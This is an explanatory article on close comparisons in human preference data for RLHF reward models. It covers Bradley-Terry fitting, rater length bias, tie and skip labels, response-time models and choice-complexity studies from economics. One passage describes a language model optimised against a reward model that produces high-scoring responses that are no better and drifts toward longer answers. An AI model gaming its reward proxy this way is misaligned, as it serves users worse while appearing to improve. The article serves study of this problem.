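# Near-ties in human preference data: rater heuristics, tie labels, skipped pairs and the rewards learned from them

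## How human comparisons train a reward model, and what counts as a near-tie

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, meant to track how good people would find that response. Developers use reward models because nobody can write "helpful, accurate and well put" as a formula, while most people can look at two answers and pick one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid raters compare responses, developers fit a reward model to the raters' choices, and then they adjust a language model so that the reward model gives its responses higher rewards.

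Many of the pairs that raters compare are close. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes a screenshot of two answers that ChatGPT offered him side by side. Their content is so similar that he uses them to show how noisy preference data can be. If he clicked on one, his click was recorded as a preference like any other.

### From a choice to a score

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed the modern form of the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each and took three to five seconds to say which they preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Its contractors,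 about 40 in all, ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs, and each pair becomes one training example made up of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. Lambert points out that both responses may be wrong, since "chosen" means only that the rater liked that response better than the other.

The reward model usually starts life as a language model. Developers remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in one that outputs a single number. To get from such numbers to human choices they need an assumption about how choices come about, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength and sets the chance of preferring A to B equal to A's share of the two strengths combined. With each strength written as $e^{r}$, where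 $r$ is the reward, this becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference $r_A - r_B$ is the reward gap, and it equals the log-odds that a rater picks A. Chess ratings work similarly, in that a difference in Elo points translates into a chance of winning. Adding 10 to every reward changes none of the probabilities, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

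Training then consists of adjusting the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

A few values show how this behaves.

| Reward gap in favour of A | Chance that the rater picks A | Loss if the rater picked A | Loss if the rater picked B |
|---|---|---|---|
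| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

How much a single label changes the rewards also depends on the gap. A label that agrees with the current scores pushes the gap wider in proportion to $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$, which is 0.5 at a gap of 0 and 0.12 at a gap of 2. So a label on a pair with equal scores moves the rewards about four times as much as one that confirms a gap of 2.

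Once fitted, the reward model stands in for the raters. The language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO, or proximal policy optimization, in the InstructGPT work) changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In the basic version Ouyang and colleagues maximised

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)},$$

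where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the model it started from. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. They added it because a reward model is only a proxy, and a language model that chases the proxy too hard ends up with responses that score well without being any better. Raters see almost none of the responses that the reward model scores at this stage. If the comparisons have taught it that an extra paragraph is worth 0.3 of reward, the extra paragraph earns 0.3 wherever it turns up, and the language model drifts towards longer answers.

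### Random-looking labels are part of the model

According to the table, at a gap of 0.5 the rater picks the lower-scored response 38% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is expected for a close pair and isn't a fault in the rater. At a gap of zero, the formula predicts that the rater is equally likely to pick either response.

Even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, many labels can favor the response with the lower reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels from the model, and 33.6% of them did so. The rate would be the same if every pair had a reward gap of about 0.68. It depends on how far apart the simulated rewards were, so it is weak evidence about human data.

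Human agreement rates don't settle the matter either. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Agreement would be 73% if every pair had a gap of 1.6, so that each rater independently picked the better response 84% of the time. It would also be 73% if raters were unanimous on 45% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 55%, or if they had firm but opposing preferences on many of the pairs.

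Bradley-Terry noise is fairly harmless because it averages out. In the simulation, the relation between the number of comparisons and the quality of the result kept the same shape with noisy labels, though the fit was slightly looser, and the authors suspect that the noise needs more comparisons to cancel. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) report a compatible result from synthetic data. When they moved the true rewards of neighbouring responses further apart without changing their order, the reward model ranked more pairs correctly, especially among the closest 10% and 30%. The advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew. On this view, near-ties add to the cost of labelling but do no other harm. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly warns that labels on overly similar pairs may become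 "noisy and expensive".

Carelessness also affects easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however large the gap. This assumption caps the probability of picking the better clip at 95%. It lowers that probability from 88% to 84% at a gap of 2 and has no effect at a gap of 0.

### Four meanings of "near-tie"

Strictly, a near-tie is a pair whose two responses differ little in the quality the rater was asked to judge. Researchers can't measure that quality directly, so they use proxies: how close the pair seemed to the rater, how evenly several raters split, or how close together a fitted reward model scores the two responses. People use "near-tie" in all four senses, though a pair can easily be a near-tie in one sense but not in another.

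Lambert's *Lecture 8* gives two answers, and we assume the question was "What is the capital of France?" Answer A is "Paris." Answer B is "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower."

If the instructions ask for correctness and the date is right, the pair is a near-tie in true quality, because both answers are correct, though they differ in style.

Now suppose the date is wrong. Under the same instructions, A is better because B contains an error. But a rater who can't check the date sees no difference in accuracy, and so perceives almost no gap in quality. The reverse can happen when a rater takes the extra detail as a sign of knowledge and perceives a large gap where the instructions would put none.

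Now suppose ten raters judge the pair, and five want a one-word answer while five want some context. The vote is even, yet none of the ten found the choice close. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual judgments from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found that raters clearly preferred opposite responses in 11% and 15% of pairs, respectively. In one example, which asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, argue that ties and disagreement should therefore be kept separate, because raters who all choose "tie" are indifferent, whereas raters who split may each have a strong preference. A five-to-five vote count alone does not distinguish between the two.

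Finally, the fitted gap is a property of the reward model. If longer answers won most of the other comparisons in the training data, the model may score B well above A even though every rater calls the pair equal. Zhang and colleagues tested a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on majority labels. On MultiPref pairs that most raters had marked as ties, it gave the response it scored higher a 66% chance of winning on average, compared with 79% on pairs where the raters agreed on a winner. For Skywork-Reward, a larger published reward model, the averages were 76% and 84%. These averages always refer to the higher-scored response, so they cannot fall below 50% and some excess is bound to appear even on ties. The difference between ties and clear preferences is therefore more informative, and for Skywork-Reward it is only 8 percentage points. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation,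 also reports that standard Bradley-Terry models often assign sizeable gaps to tied pairs.

A small difference between two responses' fitted rewards is therefore weak evidence that raters found them close, and an even vote does little to show that the responses were equally good.

### Surface cues and label formats

At a glance, the two Paris answers differ in a surface cue, a feature that a rater can see without checking the content. Surface cues include length, lists, headings and a confident tone. They may track quality, as when numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, or they may not. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeler who rewards confidence even though the answer is wrong, and notes that raters work under time pressure and from instructions that leave room for interpretation.

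The dataset also depends on which answers the rater is allowed to give. In a forced choice, the rater must name a winner. A graded label adds the strength of the preference, such as "slightly better" or "much better". A forced choice can also be graded. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on its Claude models that ran from strongly A to strongly B with no midpoint, so every rater had to lean one way. A five-point scale has a midpoint, and a rater who chooses it gives a tie label, a recorded judgment that the two responses are about equally good. Developers often discard the strength of the preference before training. In the Anthropic case, they reduced the scale to a binary label, so hesitant and emphatic preferences were treated the same in the loss.

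A rater skips a pair when they refuse or are unable to judge it, which is different from judging it a tie. Christiano and colleagues kept the two separate by letting contractors prefer one clip, mark the two as equally good, or report that they could not compare them. They counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip, which draws the fitted gap towards zero (later work gives ties a probability of their own), and left out the pairs that contractors could not compare. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to skip inputs where the task was very unclear. Such a skip doesn't show whether the responses are equal, since a rater may be sure that one of two medical answers is dangerous without knowing which.

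A rater who cannot check the date in the Paris pair should skip the pair or, if there is no skip button, mark it as a tie. Under forced choice, the rater has to pick A or B, and the dataset does not record why.

### A weak signal of quality, or a signal of something else

Suppose raters must choose between a longer and a shorter response of equal quality in each of 100 pairs. If they judge quality and err at random, the longer response wins about 50 times, and the fitted gap between long and short is near zero. If some raters choose the longer response when unsure, it might win 70 times. The log-odds of 70 to 30 are 0.85, so the reward model learns to give longer responses a bonus of about 0.85, although length added nothing to quality in any of these pairs. Collecting 10,000 more pairs from the same raters would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bonus, because averaging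 cancels errors only when they fall evenly on both sides.

Training with this loss does not distinguish the two cases. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training finds the rewards whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the choice frequencies in the data, however those frequencies arose and even if no rewards can reproduce them exactly. They also built a synthetic dataset that violated the Bradley-Terry model but had the same closest-fitting rewards as a dataset that satisfied it. With 131,072 comparisons, training on either dataset produced rewards close to that shared target. The violation showed only in the predicted choice probabilities, which had an average error of 6.6 percentage points instead of 2.8.

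A label on a close pair may be a weak signal of quality or a signal of something else, depending on what raters do when they can barely tell the two responses apart. They may apply their usual criteria less reliably, give length or tone the same weight as on every other pair, or switch to a different criterion.

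## Four accounts of how a rater answers a close comparison

Reward models often score longer responses higher than their quality warrants. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, April 2025) describes three ways raters could cause this. Raters may reward informative responses, which happen to be longer. They may mildly prefer longer responses even when the quality is the same. Or they "may fall back on a 'longer is better' heuristic" if they find the content hard to evaluate, or are too tired or careless to try.

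Shah and colleagues support the fallback hypothesis with general research on human biases but cite no experiment on raters. Either difficulty or tiredness could trigger the fallback. Difficulty would make length matter more on hard pairs, while tiredness would make it matter more late in a shift, on easy and hard pairs alike. Only a fallback triggered by difficulty is a rule switch, meaning a change of criterion on hard pairs.

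All of these behaviours can give longer responses extra wins on close pairs, so counting those wins won't show which behaviour produced them. Writing each behaviour as a formula helps show where their predictions differ.

### Each account as a formula

A rater compares two responses, A and B. Let $q$ be the true quality gap between them, positive when A is better and scaled so that a rater who judges quality alone picks A with probability $\sigma(q)$. Let $L$ be $+1$ if A is longer and $-1$ if B is longer. Length is used here as a stand-in for any surface cue.

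| Account | Chance that the rater picks A |
|---|---|
| Constant noise | $\sigma(q)$ |
| Larger noise | $\sigma\big(k(q+cL)\big)$, with $k$ smaller on hard pairs |
| Constant cue | $\sigma(q+cL)$ |
| Rule switch | $(1-s)\,\sigma(q)+s\,\sigma(hL)$, with $s$ rising as $q$ nears 0 |

Under constant noise, only quality counts, and errors on close pairs don't favour the longer response.

In the constant-cue account, the longer response gets a fixed amount $c$ added to its log-odds of winning on every pair. With $c = 0.4$, being longer counts as much as a 0.4 advantage in quality. This hardly matters when one response is far better, but a longer response that is worse by only 0.3 wins 52.5% of the time. The rater treats close pairs the same way as any others and doesn't have to feel unsure.

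In the larger-noise account, the factor $k$ reduces the influence of quality and length by the same proportion. A rater with $k = 0.5$ gives both half their usual weight, so the favoured response stays the same but is chosen less often. Without a cue, this account would be hard to test. If $k$ depended only on the size of the gap, $\sigma(kq)$ would look exactly like constant noise on pairs with smaller gaps. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result. In its model, choices depend only on the product of the rater's caution and the difference in value between the options, so no number of choices can separate the two.

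Under a rule switch, the rater judges by quality with probability $1-s$ and by length alone with probability $s$. The number $h$ sets how strongly a rater going by length favors the longer response. At $h = 1$, they pick it 73% of the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a similar model, in which a rater's scores depend on a hidden state such as stress or inattention, and the pooled labels average over states. The rule switch is a two-state version of their model, in which close pairs bring on the second state. They argue that state effects don't average out if they bias labels in one direction, as a habit of picking the longer response does. Their paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for auditing it, so it doesn't show that raters switch.

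### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Both accounts that include a constant bonus for length use $c = 0.4$. Under larger noise, $k$ is 0.5 at an exact tie and 1 at a gap of 3. Under the rule switch, $h = 1$, and raters decide by length on half of exact ties ($s = 0.5$) and never at a gap of 3 ($s = 0$).

| Account | Longer response wins an exact tie | Better response wins at $q=3$, if longer | Better response wins at $q=3$, if shorter |
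|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | 50.0% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Larger noise | 55.0% | 96.8% | 93.1% |
| Constant cue | 59.9% | 96.8% | 93.1% |
| Rule switch | 61.6% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

A researcher who looks only at exact ties can't tell whether raters switch to length when they can't tell the responses apart or use it as a constant cue. The longer response wins about 60% of ties under either account, and raising $c$ from 0.4 to 0.47 would make the two figures identical.

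Comparing ties with clear pairs in percentage points doesn't help much either. Under the constant cue, swapping which response is longer moves the win rate by 19.7 points at a tie (from 40.1% to 59.9%) and by 3.7 points at a gap of 3. The rater gives length the same weight in both cases, but the effect is about five times as large at the tie because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. A cue that decides more of the close pairs therefore doesn't prove that the rater has switched rules.

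Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often construct preferences on the spot from contextual cues. They report that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic and biased in particular directions. When they filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This counts against treating all inconsistency as random error, but a constant cue would also bias errors in one direction, so showing such a bias is not enough to distinguish between the accounts.

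### Testing for a switch on the log-odds scale

A better test uses log-odds. An analyst first sorts the pairs by quality gap, using a measure of quality that doesn't come from the choices under study. Within each band, the analyst finds A's win rate when A is longer and when B is longer, converts both rates to log-odds, and takes half the difference as the cue weight. At a gap of 3 under the constant cue, the win rates of 96.8% and 93.1% become log-odds of 3.4 and 2.6, so the cue weight is 0.4.

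In the worked example, a constant cue has a weight of 0.4 at the tie as well, so the cue weight is the same in every band. With larger noise, the cue weight is 0.2 at the tie, so it falls as pairs get closer. With the rule switch, the cue weight is zero at a gap of 3 and 0.47 at the tie, so it rises as pairs get closer.

This test needs mostly clear pairs, because raters so rarely choose the worse response in them. With a gap of 3 and 200 pairs, half with the better response longer and half with it shorter, the constant cue would lead raters to choose the worse response about three times in the first half and seven times in the second. The standard error on the cue weight would be about 0.34, nearly as large as the weight itself. The same number of pairs at an exact tie would give a standard error of 0.14.

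Even with plenty of data, several ordinary complications can make one account look like another. The next table shows the cue weight the test would yield in some invented cases.

| What the raters do | Reported weight at a tie | Reported weight at $q=3$ | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant cue, with 10% of answers at random | 0.36 | 0.19 | Rule switch |
| Constant cue, but each measured gap is 2 too high or 2 too low | 0.17 | 0.34 | Larger noise |
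| Half the raters always go by length, half always by quality | 0.47 | 0.61 | Larger noise |
| Rule switch, with $s$ falling only from 0.5 to 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.47 | Constant cue |

Random answers are the biggest problem for a claim that raters switch how they answer near ties. At the 10% rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed, the weight of a constant cue seems to double near ties, because random answers cap the win rates for clear pairs and so shrink the difference between the two kinds of pair. Before attributing a rising cue weight to a switch, a researcher has to estimate the rate of random answers separately, for example from pairs with an obvious winner.

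The test can also miss a partial switch. If raters go by length on half of ties and 28% of clear pairs, they rely on length more when the choice is hard, yet the reported weight stays flat. This happens because raters who judge by quality almost never choose the worse response on clear pairs, so even a few choices based on length move the log-odds a lot. A weight that rises with difficulty is therefore some evidence for a switch, once careless answering is ruled out, but a flat weight is much weaker evidence against one.

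### Quality measured with error

The formulas use the true gap, but researchers only have proxies for it. In the second row of the table, half of the pairs measured as ties have a true gap of 2 and the other half have a gap of −2. Most of these pairs were not close, so length had little chance to decide them, and the reported cue weight drops from 0.4 to 0.17. Measurement error distorts the cue weight less at larger gaps, so a constant cue looks like larger noise.

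A reward model's own scores are an especially poor measure here because they can already include the effect of length. Suppose developers train the model on the same raters' choices and it learns their constant cue perfectly. It then scores a pair as tied when the longer response is worse by 0.4. Raters split evenly on that pair, so length seems to have no influence.

Expert scores avoid that problem, but an expert can see gaps in quality that the rater can't. If a rater misses the wrong date in the Paris example and picks the longer answer, then by the expert's scores this looks like a strong effect of length on a clear pair, although it was a close call for the rater. A pair can be difficult for the rater without being close in quality, and a fallback triggered by difficulty should depend on what the rater can perceive. A researcher looking for this fallback would want both an expert's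 judgment of which response is better and some sign of how hard the rater found the pair.

### Cues that really track quality

Longer responses are often better, so raters who judge only quality will seem to reward length. Suppose longer responses are better by 1 on average, and true quality accounts for 60% of the variation in the measured gaps. If both the gaps and the errors are normally distributed, then among pairs measured as exact ties, the longer response is really better by 0.4 on average. Raters who ignore length would then show a cue weight of nearly 0.4 at every measured gap. If the measure is less reliable on close pairs, perhaps because they include more technical questions, the false cue weight grows near ties and resembles a switch to the length cue.

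In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares rubrics with pairwise preferences as ways of assessing quality, the longer output was also the one built to be better in 99.3% of the original comparisons. Raters picked the better output 66.9% of the time, but because length and quality almost always coincided, their choices provide almost no evidence of which one they followed. The researchers later reversed the lengths and asked returning annotators to judge the pairs again, but caution that this doesn't isolate length bias, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and regenerating an output to reach a target word count may change its quality in other ways.

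Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, so the researchers could compare one person's ratings of different responses to the same prompt. Ratings were 5.56 points higher for each standard deviation of additional length, with the model, display position and other text features held fixed. Participants also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. Those responses may have contained more facts, or their length may have made them look that way. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no independent check of factual correctness.

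The weight on length was also 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics, and it rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length. If controversial topics or long prompts produce more close pairs, the weight on length will be higher among close pairs even if closeness itself has no effect on it. Comparing close and clear pairs within the same kind of prompt would control for this.

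### Pooled raters with different tastes

Suppose half the raters always go by length, with $h = 1$, and the other half always judge quality. No rater changes criterion, but at a tie the longer response still wins 61.6% of pooled comparisons, as in the rule-switch example. The test correctly rules out the strong version of a switch here, because the reported cue weight is higher on clear pairs, but it wrongly indicates larger noise.

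An even vote can also come from raters with opposed tastes in quality. Suppose half the raters judge a pair at a gap of 3 and the other half at −3, so the vote is close to even. If every rater has a constant cue weight of 0.4, the pooled cue weight on this pair is only 0.07. A researcher who identifies near-ties by even votes will include many such pairs and underestimate how much length sways undecided raters.

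Raters seem to differ in how much they care about length. After adjusting for how widely each participant spread their ratings, Chen and colleagues estimated an average length weight of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between participants. If those weights follow a normal distribution, about one person in eleven prefers shorter responses. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations also gave length less weight, which suggests that some of the variation reflects real preferences. But the evidence for stable differences depends on the statistical model, because a second method with fewer assumptions gave an interval for length that included zero.

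Fitting each rater separately would avoid the pooling problem, but it requires far more judgments per person than most datasets contain. PRISM participants had a median of six conversations. When the researchers randomly split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.021 across all features. Simulations with real, stable differences of the estimated size gave correlations just as low, so the poor match reflects too little data per person. A convincing test for a switch would need the same people to judge many close pairs and many clear ones.

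### What response times should look like

Response times offer a second line of evidence. Psychologists often describe a choice between two options with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person collects noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, set out a simple version. Evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a speed $v$, the difference in value between the options, while random fluctuations push it up and down. The person picks A when the total reaches $a$ and B when it reaches $-a$. This gives

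$$P(\text{A}) = \sigma(2av), \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av),$$

with a mean decision time of $a^2$ when $v = 0$. The choice probabilities are those of the Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of $2av$. The model adds a prediction about time: close pairs take longer, because the evidence wanders before it reaches either threshold. With $a = 1$, an exact tie takes 1 unit of time on average, a reward gap of 1 takes 0.92 and a reward gap of 3 takes 0.60.

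In this model, a constant cue such as length adds to the drift, so raters decide a little faster between responses of equal quality but unequal length than between responses equal in both. They should be slowest when the longer response is worse by just enough to cancel its advantage in length.

Larger noise also fits if raters lower their threshold on hard pairs. For a pair with a reward gap of 3, halving the threshold from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance that the rater picks the better response from 95% to 82%, and the mean decision time from 0.60 to 0.21. A rater who is in a hurry or has stopped caring would behave this way. At an exact tie, halving the threshold cuts the mean time from 1 to 0.25, so raters who lower it only on close pairs could answer those pairs faster than clear ones.

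A quick fallback rule, such as choosing the longer response, would also break the link between closeness and response time. Suppose raters settle half of exact ties this way in 0.2 units of time and deliberate over the rest for the usual 1 unit. Their average time on ties is then 0.6 units, the same as for a clear pair with a gap of 3, so the average no longer shows the expected slowing. The rule would still be detectable in the individual times, which would fall into a fast group and a slow group.

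Fast answers to close pairs are therefore compatible with either a lowered threshold or a fallback rule, and telling the two apart requires looking at which responses raters chose. Under a lowered threshold, quality and length both lose influence on the fast answers, whereas under a fallback the fast answers should follow length closely and ignore quality. A rater might also deliberate for a while, give up and then go by length. The slow answers would then show the stronger length effect, so finding that close pairs take longer doesn't rule out a fallback.

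The distinction matters to developers who want to train on response times. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proposes a training loss for reward models that combines choices with response times. The loss relies on the fact that, with the threshold set to 1, $v$ equals the average choice, coded as $+1$ or $-1$, divided by the average decision time. For the exact ties with a quick fallback, this formula gives the longer response a reward advantage of 0.77, compared with 0.47 from the choices alone. The method treats a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference, but these choices are fast because the rater didn't compare the content.

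Recorded response times are also hard to interpret because they include the time a person spends taking in the two options. Researchers often treat that time as fixed, but Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks it may depend on the text. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), where raters judged single answers, the initial screening went faster for one system whose answers were often shorter. When raters compare two responses, total length affects reading time and the difference in length may affect the choice, so a researcher has to account for both before treating a slow answer as a sign of hesitation. Li and colleagues add that crowdworkers' response times are less reliable because their attention varies.

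Most preference data doesn't allow this analysis because, as Echenique and colleagues point out, the standard datasets for aligning language models don't yet record response times.

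## Experiments on hard choices outside AI

Economists and psychologists have studied hard choices for decades, usually with options much simpler than two pages of text, such as lotteries or cartons of orange juice. Because researchers know everything the chooser can see and can vary one feature at a time, they can tell more easily than with preference data whether people choose more randomly or change their criteria as a choice gets harder. How far the results apply to raters depends on what made the choice hard.

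### Close in value, or hard to compare

A choice can be hard because the options are nearly equal in value, or because it takes work to see which is better. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) separates these two causes with examples such as three phone plans. The last column adds the monthly bill for a customer who uses 11.35 gigabytes.

| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per gigabyte | Monthly bill |
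|---|---|---|---|
| X | $11.00 | $3.45 | $50.16 |
| X′ | $32.00 | $1.60 | $50.16 |
| Y | $10.95 | $4.45 | $61.46 |

For this customer, X and X′ each beat Y by $11.30. Choosing between X and Y is easy, because X costs five cents more in fees and saves a dollar on every gigabyte. Choosing between X′ and Y means setting a much higher fee against much cheaper data. Shubatt and Yang's measure of ease rises with the ratio

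$$\frac{|v_x - v_y|}{d(x,y)},$$

where $v$ is the value of an option and $d$ is the distance between the two options across their features. If distance is the sum of the dollar differences on the fee and the data charge, the ratio is 0.99 for X against Y and 0.21 for X′ against Y.

Options that are nearly tied in value can also be easy to choose between. If a fourth plan matched X but cost one cent less, almost everyone who noticed would take it. A Bradley-Terry model with rewards based on price, however, would predict a nearly even split. Similarly, two model responses that differ by one misspelt word are close in value and easy to compare, the reverse of the Paris pair with the wrong date.

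Shubatt and Yang tested their measures on large sets of choices between two multi-attribute goods, two lotteries or two streams of dated payments. For the goods, the experimenters set the value of each feature, so every choice had a right answer. When people saw a problem again, they were 15 percentage points more likely to choose differently if it had the highest level of tradeoff complexity rather than the lowest. They also took longer, felt less sure and made more errors. Neither closeness in value nor differences between people could fully explain these results.

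In their model, a hard comparison between two options adds noise without favouring either one. This is a version of the larger-noise account in which $k$ depends on how hard the comparison is. It can be detected from choices because difficulty varies while the gap stays the same.

Inconsistency is a poor way to detect whether people switched to a different rule, though, because a customer who always takes the lower monthly fee when confused will give the same answer every time. Contradictions rose, so no such rule took over completely, but some people may still have used one some of the time.

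Lottery experiments also suggest that difficulty matters more than closeness. *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, which covers a million decisions in 11,000 problems, reports that complexity explained more of the estimated errors than closeness did. The main component of complexity was how dissimilar the two lotteries were beyond their difference in value. According to the same paper, noise can also be mistaken for a preference, in this case risk aversion. If the riskier lottery is usually the better one, extra errors produce extra safe choices. Likewise, if the shorter response is better in most of the pairs raters see, extra noise alone will give longer responses more wins.

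### Harder choices as noisier choices

The simplest way to model a hard choice is to hold people's tastes fixed and let the size of their errors change. Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, fitted such a model to ten datasets. Four recorded actual behaviour, such as yogurt purchases, and six came from surveys with hypothetical options. They measured the complexity of each choice by its entropy,

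$$H = -\sum_i \pi_i \ln \pi_i,$$

where $\pi_i$ is the predicted chance of choosing option $i$. Entropy is zero when one option is certain to win, 0.33 when two options have chances of 90% and 10%, and 0.69 when both have 50%. Three equally attractive options give 1.10. For a pair, entropy depends only on the reward gap, so it measures closeness and misses the difficulty that Shubatt and Yang isolate.

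Swait and Adamowicz multiplied all the attribute weights by a common scale factor, $\exp(\theta_1 H + \theta_2 H^2)$, which plays the same role as $k$. A smaller factor means noisier choices. They rejected a constant scale in eight of the ten datasets. The table gives values of the factor calculated from their estimates for four of those eight. The factor is 1 when one option is certain to be chosen.

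| Dataset | Choices | Lowest scale factor | Scale factor when all options tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yogurt purchases | 1,641 | 0.36 | 11.3 |
| Orange juice survey | 1,120 | 0.42 | 3.4 |
| Commuting in São Paulo | 2,826 | 0.53 | 1.2 |
| Campsite survey (West) | 13,955 | 0.97 | 1.2 |

In all eight datasets, the scale factor falls at moderate entropy and then recovers, whereas it would keep falling if people simply got noisier as options got closer. Swait and Adamowicz had predicted this pattern, reasoning that people perceive almost identical options as almost identical, which leaves less room for error. The evidence for the recovery is weaker than for the fall, because the scale factor multiplies the differences between options and has almost no effect when those differences are near zero. The size of the effect varies widely, and in the largest dataset the fall is under 3%.

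This model cannot detect a rule switch, because it scales every weight by the same factor. A better check uses willingness to pay, which is the ratio of two weights, such as the weight on a minute of travel time divided by the weight on a dollar. Larger noise shrinks both weights but doesn't change their ratio. *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, a study of travel choices, varied five features of the survey's design. All five affected how consistently people chose, but they had no systematic effect on willingness to pay. For a rater, the equivalent ratio is how much quality they would give up for a longer response. The travel result favours the larger-noise account, although the complexity came from the survey's design and not from close options in particular.

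DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, measured the complexity of choice sets in five ways and found that it significantly affected welfare estimates, the money values that economists derive from people's choices. This doesn't have to mean that people's tastes changed, because a logit model that ignores changes in noise gives biased estimates of taste, as Swait and Adamowicz point out.

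### When the weights change

To test whether people change criteria, researchers need a model that lets some weights rise while others fall. Swait and Adamowicz built one for a survey of 280 grocery shoppers in their working paper *Choice Task Complexity and Decision Strategy Selection* (1997). Each shopper faced up to 16 choices among three orange juices that differed in brand, grade, sweetness, pack size and price, and some choices included the option to buy nothing. Excluding missing answers left 3,942 choices.

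Swait and Adamowicz first calculated the entropy of every choice by giving all the attributes equal weight, so their measure of complexity did not come from the choices they wanted to explain. They then assumed that a shopper making a choice is in one of several hidden states, each with its own attribute weights $\beta_s$. The chance of being in state $s$, written $W_s$, depends on the entropy $H$ of the current choice and on $\psi$, the total entropy of the choices before it. The predicted chance of picking juice $i$, with attributes $x_i$, averages over the states:

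$$P(i) = \sum_s W_s(H,\psi)\,\frac{e^{\beta_s \cdot x_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta_s \cdot x_j}}.$$

The model with three states fitted best by the Akaike criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. It scored 7,290, compared with 7,473 for one state and 7,302 for four.

In the first state, shoppers chose mostly by brand and sweetness. In the second, they used a few features of two of the brands. In the third, they used all five kinds of information. As entropy rose above about 0.6, the first state became more likely and the third less likely. The same happened as shoppers worked through the survey. On the first choice of a session, the estimated share in the brand-and-sweetness state rises from 27% at an entropy of 0.6 to 55% at 1.2, while the share using all the information falls from 57% to 28%. These figures reverse the sign of the score that assigns shoppers to states,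 because the printed equations and estimates imply a shift in the opposite direction from the one the paper describes.

The result looks a lot like a rule switch, since brand works much like a surface cue and gained influence as choices got harder. Difficulty and tiredness, the two triggers that Shah and colleagues suggest for raters, both seem to have contributed.

The estimates give reasons for doubt. Swait and Adamowicz treat a weight as unused when it is not statistically significant, but several weights in the second state are very large and too imprecise to show whether shoppers used them. In the first state, price still mattered for three of the four brands. The weight on sweetness for the Old South brand goes from +1.0 in the third state to −6.1 in the first, so shoppers went from liking sweetened juice to strongly avoiding it. Larger noise can't reverse a preference, and simplifying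 shouldn't. Lasting differences in taste between shoppers could produce such a reversal, and the model has no term for them.

The published version, *The Influence of Task Complexity on Consumer Choice* (Swait and Adamowicz, 2001), claims more cautiously that the model reflects "changing aggregate preferences" as complexity changes and the task goes on. *Complexity effects in choice experiments-based models* provides some evidence that people change their criteria. It varied the number of options, the number of attributes and how close the best options were in utility, and found that complexity and decision time affected people's strategies and tastes as well as their errors.

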